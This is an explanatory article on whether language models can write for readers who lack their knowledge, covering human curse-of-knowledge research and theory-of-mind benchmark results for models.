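# Can language models simulate an uninformed reader's perspective?

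## What does simulating an uninformed reader involve?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models to write for others, for example to produce handover notes, summaries, or explanations of a diagnosis or a piece of code. The model often has more information about the subject than the reader does. An uninformed reader is someone who lacks a fact, some context or a skill that the writer has and that matters for understanding the text. To write well for such a reader, the model has to work out how the text looks to them. Whether someone is an uninformed reader depends on the text, so a surgeon is an uninformed reader of a plumber's notes.

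Take a small case. A manager at a chain of clinics pastes a thread of 140 messages into a model and asks for a one-page note to Tom, a colleague who joins the project on Monday and has read none of it. The draft contains this sentence:

> After Leeds we paused the switch, so reception should keep using the backup.

Everyone in the thread would understand it. Tom doesn't know that "the switch" is the move to new booking software, or that a trial at the Leeds branch lost a day's appointments. He will notice both holes and can ask about them. "The backup" is worse. The team uses the word for the paper diary at the front desk, while Tom, who knows perfectly well what a backup is, will think of a saved copy of the booking data. He won't ask, because as far as he can tell nothing is missing. This version works:

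> We have paused the move to the new booking software because a trial at the Leeds branch lost a day's appointments. Until the supplier fixes the fault, reception should keep writing appointments in the paper diary.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tests the "backup" kind of trap with language models in Tom's place. One of its contracts uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A reader who sees only that clause will probably think the duty covers a lookalike name outside the exhibit, and nothing in the clause suggests otherwise. Another test used vocabularies made up for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented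 words and 15% for words in their usual sense. These were multiple-choice questions put to a model, so the figures don't carry over to people, but their order suggests that a familiar word with a private meaning may mislead a reader more than an unfamiliar word does.

### The three parties and what separates them

In this case, the manager requests the text, the model writes it, and Tom, the reader, has to use it. The requester and the reader are often the same person, as when somebody asks a model to explain a letter from their bank. When they are different people, the requester's approval is weak evidence that the text works for the reader. The manager was also in the thread, so they would approve the Leeds sentence without hesitation.

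Some of what the model knows and Tom doesn't comes from the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. A prompt holds the request and whatever comes with it, such as files, earlier messages and web search results. How much fits depends on the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a window of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's current flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The clinic's thread would take up a very small part of that. The software around the model can also add notes from past conversations, or replace a long history with a summary that the model wrote. What the model knows from the current prompt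 is context knowledge. Some of it may be new even to the requester, which is one reason people struggle with reports from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools.

The rest is trained-in knowledge, stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose the thread mentions an "HL7 feed" without explaining it. The model can still use the term correctly because its training text contained plenty about HL7, a family of standards for exchanging health records, but Tom may never have heard of it. Trained-in knowledge becomes sparse after the knowledge cutoff, the date up to which training gives a model reliable information about the world. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Tom may know more than the model about anything more recent, unless the prompt supplies the information.

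Only one of these two stores can be emptied. Anyone can start a fresh instance of the same model and show it the draft note without the thread. This blinded copy lacks the information in the thread, but it still has its trained-in knowledge, such as what HL7 is. No prompt can remove that knowledge, so the model has to simulate its absence.

A gap in skill remains even when the reader has all the facts. Tom could receive the complete error log from Leeds with every abbreviation spelled out and still not see what went wrong, because he has never read an error log. Wu and Xiao's results happen to isolate this gap. On 1,244 questions whose prompt stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra applied that meaning 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63%. A writer who assumes the reader has the same skills will supply the right facts and still confuse a reader who needed smaller steps or a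 worked example.

### Common ground and audience design

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argued that speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, which they called audience design. To do this, speakers rely on common ground, the information that both sides share and know that they share. In their example, Anne says to Pierre "the man you met yesterday". Pierre may have met a dozen men yesterday, but he knows that Anne was there only when he met Jacques, so she must mean Jacques. A stranger who overheard the phrase would hear every word and still not know who the man was.

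Clark and Murphy name three sources from which people judge what is common ground: belonging to the same community, having seen or experienced something together, and having taken part in the same conversation. Two Parisians, for example, can take for granted what every Parisian knows. Tom and the manager belong to the same community, so the note needn't explain what a reception desk is. But they don't share the conversation in which "Leeds" and "the backup" got their meanings.

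Listeners rely on audience design as much as speakers do. In an experiment that Clark and Murphy report, a researcher handed Stanford students a photograph of President Reagan with his budget director, David Stockman, whom far fewer people would recognise. He asked some of them, "You know who this man is, don't you?", and they answered that it was Reagan. He asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", and only two of 20 took him to mean Reagan. "This man" was equally ambiguous in both questions, and the students resolved it by asking themselves which man the speaker could expect them to identify.

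This habit helps people when the speaker has judged the common ground correctly, but it makes the mistake worse when the speaker has misjudged it. Tom assumes that whoever wrote "the backup" had good reason to think he could identify it, so he settles on the only backup he can think of.

Misunderstandings rarely last in conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe what they call grounding, the process by which two people establish, as they talk, that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. The speaker watches for evidence such as a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a next remark that fits. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?". Her reply shows him that the question hasn't got through, so he confirms that this is what he asked. Abbaschian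 (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites an estimate that people start such a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. The writer of a note gets none of this evidence while writing, and has to simulate the reader instead.

A little information theory shows how much can hang on context. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

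uncertainty(M | U) = uncertainty(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the doubt that remains even for someone who has the context. The second, called conditional mutual information, is the doubt that only the context can clear up. The Leeds sentence leaves people in the clinic's thread with almost no doubt of the first kind. Nearly all of Tom's doubt is of the second kind, so he can't reduce it by rereading the sentence, however carefully. Cheng and Cotterell's model of communication assumes that speaker and listener have the same context. They say this assumption often fails in practice, and it does for Tom.

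### Stating, predicting and writing

People who ask whether a model "understands what the reader knows" may mean any of three tasks. The first is to state what the reader doesn't know, for example by judging whether Tom knows that "the backup" means the paper diary. The second is to predict where the reader would get stuck, or what they would answer or do, such as what Tom will tell reception on Monday morning. The third is to write a note that gets Tom to do the right thing.

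Stating what a reader knows and predicting what the reader will do are both part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) calls identifying a mental state explicit theory of mind, and using it to predict or evaluate behaviour applied theory of mind. Some clinical patients correctly identify what another person believes but fail to use it when they predict what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (2024), a set of short stories with questions for language models, tests these abilities separately. Its questions ask whether a character is likely to be aware of a key fact, what the character will do next, and whether the character's behaviour is reasonable.

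Both tasks can even go differently inside one reply. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters who overhear a language they don't know. One character said that it couldn't understand a word, and then added that the talk had been something about the parking lot, which was correct. The model had stated the limit of the character's knowledge and broken it in the next sentence. (The title refers to a well-known finding about people, who let their own knowledge colour their judgement of what others know.)

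Writing for an uninformed reader is a further ability, separate from predicting what that reader will understand. A model might correctly predict that Tom won't understand "HL7 feed" and then explain it with two more terms he has never met. It might also write a clear note without simulating Tom at all, by following a rule such as "define every name that doesn't appear in the reader's own messages". A high score on questions about what a character knows is therefore weak evidence that a model can write for that character, and a clear note doesn't prove that the model could have predicted what would confuse its reader.

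### A test for simulated ignorance

For prediction there is a clean test, and many experiments on simulated ignorance are versions of it. Let R be everything the reader has seen, and let H be a fact that the model has and the reader lacks. Ask the model to answer as the reader would. Then change H, leave R exactly as it was, and ask again. The reader never had access to H, so the reader's answer can't depend on it, and neither should the simulation's. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the condition applies to probabilities:

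P(answer | R, H = h₁) = P(answer | R, H = h₂)

In the clinic case, R is the draft note and H is what the team means by "the backup", which is the paper diary in one version of the thread and a spreadsheet on a shared drive in the other. The model reads the thread and the note, then must predict what Tom will think "the backup" means. If its answer changes from the diary to the spreadsheet when the thread changes, the model's own knowledge has leaked into its simulation of Tom. Leakage here means any influence on a simulated person's answer from knowledge that the person is meant to lack.

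Zhang built 480 scenes in this way, each with a twin that changes only the hidden fact. In one, a character who knows no Spanish hears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what they said. In the twin, the mechanics mention a different object in a different place. A reply scores one point for naming a detail from its own version and loses one for naming a detail from the twin. Lucky guesses cancel out. A character who says "check the basement" in both versions gains a point in the one where the object is in the basement and loses a point in the other. R isn't quite fixed here, because different Spanish words sound different even to someone who can't understand them. Zhang leaves out foreign words that resemble their English counterparts, which mostly prevents the character from guessing the meaning from the sound.

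A model could pass the test every time by having every uninformed person answer "I don't know", so passing isn't enough to make a simulation good. Zhang's scenes therefore have control versions in which the character can hear and understand the speech, and the reply should use it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) use a stricter standard, the answer of a blinded copy of the model. They gave models 65 scenarios that call for a yes or no about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that differed only in the person's race and gender. They also ran each scenario with both details removed, then measured how close a model came to that blinded answer when it had the details but tried to disregard them. The blinded copy still has all of the model's trained-in knowledge and skill,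 though, so its answer may differ from Tom's.

The test suits knowledge given in the context, because an experimenter can swap one sentence of a prompt for another. Facts learned in training are much harder to swap, and skills aren't facts. For both, the natural approach is to compare the model's answers with those of real people who lack the knowledge or skill.

### Why writing differs

The test would give the wrong verdict if applied to the note itself, because a note that stayed the same whatever the hidden fact was would be useless to Tom. The note should tell him whether the backup is a diary or a spreadsheet. A good writer constantly uses H to decide which facts the reader is missing and which of those matter.

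The writer must not presuppose H. A sentence can assert anything the model knows, but whatever it takes for granted has to be in R already or in the note itself. The failing sentence took the Leeds trial for granted, and the repaired one told Tom about it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, define an information gap as an expression whose interpretation needs information that neither the text nor R provides. They look for gaps with a reader model, a second model given only what the reader has seen. It lists the questions that the reader would need answered, then searches for each answer, first around the puzzling phrase, then in the whole text and then in R. It has to quote the passage that answers each question, and if it can't find one, the text has a gap.

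That procedure catches "after Leeds", but it could miss "the backup" if the reader model doesn't flag ordinary words as unclear. A better check for that phrase is to ask the reader model what reception should do on Monday and compare its answer with what the team meant.

A model can leave H out of a question and still assume that the reader has seen the rest of the conversation. Christian and Mazor gave two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tool for sending a question to a blinded copy of themselves. The models mostly removed the person's race and gender, as the task required, but sometimes they then sent the scenario without the question, as though the copy had already seen the conversation.

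## How well do people imagine knowing less than they do?

People are the natural baseline for a language model that has to write for someone who knows less, and they find the task hard too. Someone who knows a fact tends to overestimate how many others know it or how easily they could work it out. This bias, called the curse of knowledge, also affects judgements of what a less informed person will understand. Its strength depends heavily on the task, and one of its best-known demonstrations turned out to be much weaker than it first seemed.

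### Hindsight

Research on the curse grew out of work on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them would have heard of. The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended, with a different outcome for each group, so the sentence was false for three of them.

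Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, and in all 24 comparisons people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

That might be reasonable, since news of a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggests. So Fischhoff asked new students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The difference was still 9.2 points. He asked others to guess the answers of students at other universities who didn't know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points.

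This last version applies the previous section's test for simulated ignorance to people, with the outcome as the hidden fact. Students who had read that the British won thought uninformed students would give a British victory a 39% chance. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won said 19%. Both groups were imagining people who had read the same passage, so their estimates should have been equal.

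Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed to matter. One detail in the passage was that British officers became cautious only after some bad defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Telling students to ignore the outcome didn't remove this effect either. A writer choosing facts for a summary may therefore pick some that stand out only because the writer knows how things ended.

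*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on the subject. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments, from 2024 and 2025, and one successful attempt. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and repeated the version in which people answer as if they didn't know the outcome. It found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). An effect of that size in so large a sample is unlikely to be due to chance, so the bias is probably real, though it won't necessarily appear in every sample.

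### The market experiment

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) introduced the term "curse of knowledge". Camerer and colleagues suspected that a better-informed person, such as the seller of a used car, can't accurately work out what a less informed buyer thinks, although economists usually assumed the opposite. They wanted to know whether money and competition would correct the error.

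They had 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Two months later they gave the same reports to other students, with the true 1980 earnings filled in. These informed students traded an asset that paid out the average prediction of the original 51. To price it correctly, they had to disregard the true figure. Camerer and colleagues described their guesses with a simple formula:

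informed guess = w × true earnings + (1 − w) × uninformed prediction

A w of 0 means the guesser disregarded the true figure, and a w of 1 means the guesser assumed that everyone else knew it too. Suppose the uninformed students predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. An informed student who guesses that they predicted $3.40 has a w of 0.4.

Market prices settled between the two extremes. Informed students who made the same guesses alone, for a dollar per close answer, showed about twice as much bias as the traders. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Trading seems to have helped because the less biased traders knew roughly that they were less biased and acted slightly more often. Telling people the correct answer after every guess did not change the bias.

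As a control, Camerer and colleagues asked 31 students who had not seen the true earnings to guess what the original 51 had predicted. Their guesses scattered around the right answer with no consistent bias. So students can guess what other students think, but they go wrong once they know a fact that the others lack.

### Predicting what novices can do

The most quoted illustration of the curse of knowledge is an experiment from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, a short summary of the study, the tappers expected listeners to name half of the songs, but the listeners named 2.5%. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* gives the total as 120 songs, so listeners got three right. The curse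 may not account for the whole gap. Hardly anyone has tried to name a tune from knocks on a table, so the tappers may also have had little idea how hard that is.

Experience at work can also mislead people about how hard a task is for novices. Hinds (1999) had experts predict how long novices would need for a task. According to a summary by Think Insights, a consultancy site, the experts consistently underestimated the novices' difficulties.

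Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, observed the curse of knowledge develop as people learned. They had 131 students go through 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, the students saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. Tullis and Feder knew how hard each question was because 100 other students had already answered them all.

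By the third round, the students' average estimate was further from the truth, and they had also become worse at telling which questions others would find hard. Both changes were modest, around a third of a standard deviation. The second is more serious for a writer, because a writer who can't tell which parts readers will find hard doesn't know where to put the explanation. Overestimating readers by the same amount everywhere can be corrected by explaining everything a little more fully.

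### The violin study

In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported that the curse of knowledge affects adults even in a task that most five-year-olds can do. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) describe the study and their attempts to repeat it.

The participants read a story with pictures. Vicki plays her violin in a room with four coloured containers, puts it in the blue one and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to a different container, then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants give the probability that Vicki will look first in each container when she comes back. Vicki didn't see what Denise did, so blue is the obvious answer.

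One group read that Denise had moved the violin to the red container, a second read that it was the purple one, and a third read only that it was "another container". The red container is now where Vicki left her violin, so she might plausibly look there. Someone who knows that the violin is in the red container may overestimate the chance that she will. Vicki has no similar reason to look in the purple container.

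In Birch and Bloom's data, people who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red 34% and blue 59%, while people who didn't know where it was gave red 23% and blue 71%. People who knew that it was in the purple container showed no significant bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' predictions when they can find a plausible reason for the distorted prediction.

The original study had about 50 people in each group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated it seven times, with 3,074 people in total, and found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. Only two of the seven runs gave a statistically significant result on their own. In the largest run, people who knew the violin was in the red container put the chance that its owner would look there first at 22%, compared with 17% for people who didn't know where the violin was.

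Two other results also weaken the original interpretation. Across all seven runs, people who knew the violin was in the red container weren't reliably less likely to say that Vicki would look in the blue one. In one run, people gave red a high rating even when the story didn't mention anyone moving the violin, so knowing where it was can't have been the reason. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that effects this small may hardly matter in everyday life.

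The remaining effect is a small pull towards what one knows, in a task that adults mostly get right. Fischhoff's effect was probably larger because people can work out Vicki's belief by a rule, from what she saw, but have no rule for judging how probable a British victory looks to someone who doesn't know the result. They have to consult their own impression, which their knowledge has already changed. A colleague's note involves both kinds of judgement. Working out that Tom wasn't in the thread is easy, but judging whether "the backup" would seem clear to him is much harder.

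### Speakers and listeners

Researchers disagree about how soon people in conversation take their partner's view into account. Horton and Keysar (1996) had speakers describe shapes on a screen to a listener. Sometimes the speaker could also see a second shape that the listener couldn't, which made it tempting to say something like "the small circle". Speakers with plenty of time mostly avoided comparisons that would mean nothing to the listener, but speakers in a hurry didn't. Horton and Keysar argued that people first plan what to say from their own point of view, then correct it if they have time.

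In Keysar's director task, which tests listeners, a participant moves objects around a set of shelves on instructions from a "director" who sits on the other side and can't see into some of the slots. When the director asks for the small candle, participants often glance at the smallest candle they can see, and sometimes reach for it, even when the director can't see it.

Other researchers have replied to Keysar that people use common ground early, but imperfectly. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) tracked listeners' eyes in a similar task. Almost from the start, listeners favoured the objects that both people could see, though they still gave the hidden object some looks. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt draw on such work to argue that adults quickly use what they know about other people's beliefs, particularly in live conversation. Both sides accept that people make self-centred mistakes, but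 they disagree about whether people consider their partner's view from the beginning or only as a late correction, which a writer at least has time to make.

Speakers tend to overestimate how often listeners understand them. In Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), people said ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one particular meaning. They thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, so they understood 61%. Keysar and Henly also played recordings to 37 people who already knew what each speaker meant, and these overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time. The overhearers didn't overestimate despite knowing the intended meaning, so at least some of the speakers' confidence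 must have come from saying the sentences themselves.

Familiarity with the listener may make the problem worse. People tend to believe they communicate better with close friends than with strangers. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue that this closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they are understood.

### Why knowledge gets in the way

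One explanation is a failure of inhibition. To think like someone who lacks a fact, you have to suppress it, and you can't do so completely. If this is right, the bias should appear only in people who know the fact, and it should be stronger in those who are bad at suppressing things, such as young children. The results in Birch and Bloom's *Children Are Cursed* fit both predictions. Younger children showed more bias than older ones, and they showed it only when they knew more than the other person.

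The main rival explanation is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. An answer you know comes quickly, and you mistake that ease for a sign that the answer is obvious to everybody. This account predicts a bias even in people who don't know the answer, as long as the question feels familiar. Birch and colleagues (2017) found that students who had seen some questions on an earlier day, without the answers, expected more of their peers to know the answers than students new to the questions did. Inhibition can't explain this result, because the students who had seen the questions before had no answers to suppress.

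An older study by Keysar and Bly fits either account. They taught one group that the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and another group that it means the future looks gloomy. According to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, each group thought an uninformed listener would give the idiom the meaning they had just learned. Perhaps they couldn't put that meaning out of mind, or perhaps it had come to feel natural.

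Tullis and Feder offer a third explanation. They conclude from their trivia experiments that as the students learned the answers, they lost good evidence of which questions were difficult. If you hesitate over a question, you learn that it is hard, but once you have learned all the answers, they all come quickly. In the first round, the students relied too much on whether they had got an answer right and how fast. They relied on this less in later rounds, but their estimates still got worse. Reducing their reliance on their own knowledge experimentally didn't improve the estimates either. If the problem were a failure to suppress their own experience, they should have relied on it more and more as they learned.

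Fischhoff made a similar suggestion about hindsight, that people fit a new fact into everything else they know about a subject as soon as they learn it, which changes how they see the rest. Camerer and colleagues give an example from their company reports. One report included a remark that an acquisition had cut a firm's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A student who knows this sees the remark as an obvious forecast, while one who doesn't may overlook it. The informed student could try to ignore the 1980 figure and still find the remark obvious.

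### What helps

Warnings and rewards mostly don't correct the bias, which suggests that it isn't only a lack of effort or attention. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which researchers warned people about the bias or told them to concentrate on the other person's perspective, and neither reduced it. In another study, rewards and penalties made no difference to accounting decisions. Neither payment nor feedback eliminated the bias among the students in the market experiment.

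There is at least one exception. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first judged its probability in hindsight, then judged how probable it would have seemed in foresight. Their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias. Unlike Fischhoff's students, who gave only one estimate, these people gave both, which may have made it obvious that the two should differ.

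Withholding the fact from people is more reliable. In the usual false-belief test for children, which researchers now also give to language models, Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to another box. Three-year-olds typically say that Sally will look where the ball really is. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021), Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues gave 230 children a version in which the experimenter sometimes didn't reveal where the ball had gone. Without that information, three-year-olds did significantly better and matched five- and six-year-olds. The result may overstate their ability, because some of them may have picked Sally's box only because it was the one place the story had definitely linked to the ball.

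A writer can't unlearn the subject, but can show the draft to someone who never learned it. In the market experiment, the 31 students who hadn't seen the true earnings guessed the uninformed predictions without any consistent error. If no uninformed reader is available, Keysar and Henly's findings on overhearers suggest that even an informed colleague may be a better judge than the writer.

Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* reports an experiment in which Chinese speakers tried to convey particular meanings to Chinese listeners. The speakers overestimated the listeners' success by 26 percentage points. The listeners overestimated it by 41, believing they had identified the meaning 85% of the time. A test reader who says a note is clear may therefore have misread it, so it is safer for the writer to ask what the note tells them to do.

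## Do theory-of-mind tests show that models track what others do not know?

Researchers now give language models several false-belief stories, including the one about Sally and her ball. In another, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model is asked what the person thinks is in it. The right answer is chocolate, because that is what the person believes, but anyone who answers from their own knowledge of what is in the bag will say popcorn.

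Current models usually pass tests that use stories this simple. They are less reliable at predicting what an unaware person will do, or at following what several people know about each other. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model can predict what a reader will understand.

### A short history, 1983 to 2024

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. By the time researchers gave it to language models, the classic stories were widely available online, so a model might have memorised the answers. To rule this out, Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new stories. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

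Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories that removed the false belief. In one version, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and the label no longer matters. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones, which suggests that it was responding to a familiar pattern rather than working out what the person could see.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in later research. Models often matched or beat people on stories about characters' beliefs, but failed when researchers made simple changes to the stories. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but researchers still take those failures into account when they build tests.

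### Frontier models in 2026

FANToM, a test from 2023, uses conversations that people join late or leave early. The model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question about who knows what. The strictest score gives credit for a piece of information only if the model answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun on newer models, in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%. The rerun used a fifth of the original test and had another model grade the answers, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is large.

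Opus 4.8 made an error similar to what goes wrong in a badly written handover note. Josue tells a group about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Opus 4.8 counted Nathaniel among those who knew the story, apparently because Josue had told "the group". GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake and left out people who had plainly been listening, because they never said they had understood.

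Harder tests ask about beliefs about beliefs, but many of these questions are easier than they look. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake move and saw each other watching, the answer is wherever the cake went, and there is no need to keep the four people apart. You and colleagues therefore count how many different events a question depends on. They take the question apart into "where does Amy think it is?", "where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?" and so on, find the latest event that settles each part, and count the distinct events:

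effective order = number of distinct events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

Here s₁ is the event that settles the first part, and k is the number of people named. The cake question names four people but has an effective order of 1. Hi-ToM, an older test, has 120 questions that name four people, but only three have an effective order of 4. For 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the object's true location or the answer to a question that names fewer people, so a model could answer correctly without tracking everyone. The same problem affects a test on which Street and colleagues reported that models had reached adult human performance.

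You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions whose effective order equals the number of people named. Without extended reasoning, four frontier models averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief, 44.6% with two people and 20.0% with four. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92%, 62% and 32.5%. Extended reasoning raised the models' average on four-person questions to 60.5%. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories got only a third of the questions right overall.

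Almost no notes require the writer to track four layers of belief, but many require two. To predict how Tom will read "the backup", the writer has to consider what Tom thinks the writer believes.

### One story, three questions

*SimpleToM* involves only one layer of belief. In its best-known story, which is two sentences long, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she pays, whether that was reasonable.

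The 1,147 stories cover ten everyday situations, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws and locked phones. Language models wrote the stories, and only those that all three human annotators found valid were kept. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

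| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The scores below 50% are the most revealing, because guessing would get about half of these questions right. GPT-4o got only 15% right, so it usually condemned people for ignoring something they couldn't have known. This looks like the curse of knowledge, with the model judging Mary by what it knows itself.

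One of GPT-4o's answers shows how the error happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to a community garden. Prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o started with the snake in the toolbox, inferred that the neighbour would be worried about safety, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. The answer never addressed how the neighbour could know about the snake. People who answered a sample of 150 questions scored much more evenly across the three types.

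GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the table doesn't describe the best models of late 2026. A more recent result doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. In Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Jev-ToM*, GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% on 891 SimpleToM questions when it had to give only an answer's label. This overall score doesn't show which kind of question caused the errors.

### The explicit-to-applied gap

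The difference between the first column and the other two is the explicit-to-applied gap. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena and colleagues define it as a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, a gap of 70.5 percentage points. GPT-5's gap on the same kind of question is 34.1 points (see the table above). A model that is bad at both kinds of question also has a small gap, so a small gap doesn't necessarily indicate good performance.

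Saxena and colleagues then reminded Llama of its own answer about awareness by inserting that question and answer before the question about behaviour. Accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2%, closing about half of the gap. In *SimpleToM*, the same kind of reminder helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet even more, raising its accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement.

Both methods find a large gap between awareness and behaviour, but its exact size depends on how researchers score the answers. In *SimpleToM*, Llama-3.1-8B scores 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour, a gap of 49.6 points. Saxena and colleagues counted whichever option the model assigned the higher probability as its answer, which may account for some of the difference between the two results.

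*DialToM* (2026) makes a similar distinction but calls explicit theory of mind "literal" and applied theory of mind "functional."

### Missing capacity or unused competence?

The gap may exist because models lack some of the reasoning that leads from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", or because they have that reasoning but often fail to use it. The first problem calls for better models, while the second might need only a better prompt.

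The reminder's effect favours the second reading, because the reminder changed the prediction even though it contained only the model's own answer and no outside information about Mary. Saxena and colleagues also briefly retrained a small part of Llama's weights on an answered example. Combined with the reminder, this brought accuracy on behaviour to 69.7%, so most of the improvement came from the reminder.

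Still, the reminder gives the model a hint that awareness matters, and prompts without that hint help much less. "Think step by step" raised GPT-4o's score on judgement from 15.3% to 39.2%. Adding an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of raised it to 86.7%. Chung and colleagues found something similar in Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Most of its improvement on later questions came from seeing the related question, and the predicted mental state itself had mixed effects.

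This limits how much the reminder helps a writer. A writer who adds "does Tom know what 'the backup' means?" to a prompt has already found the phrase that will mislead Tom. A general instruction to consider what the reader knows is easier to add, but the model then has to find the misleading phrase itself.

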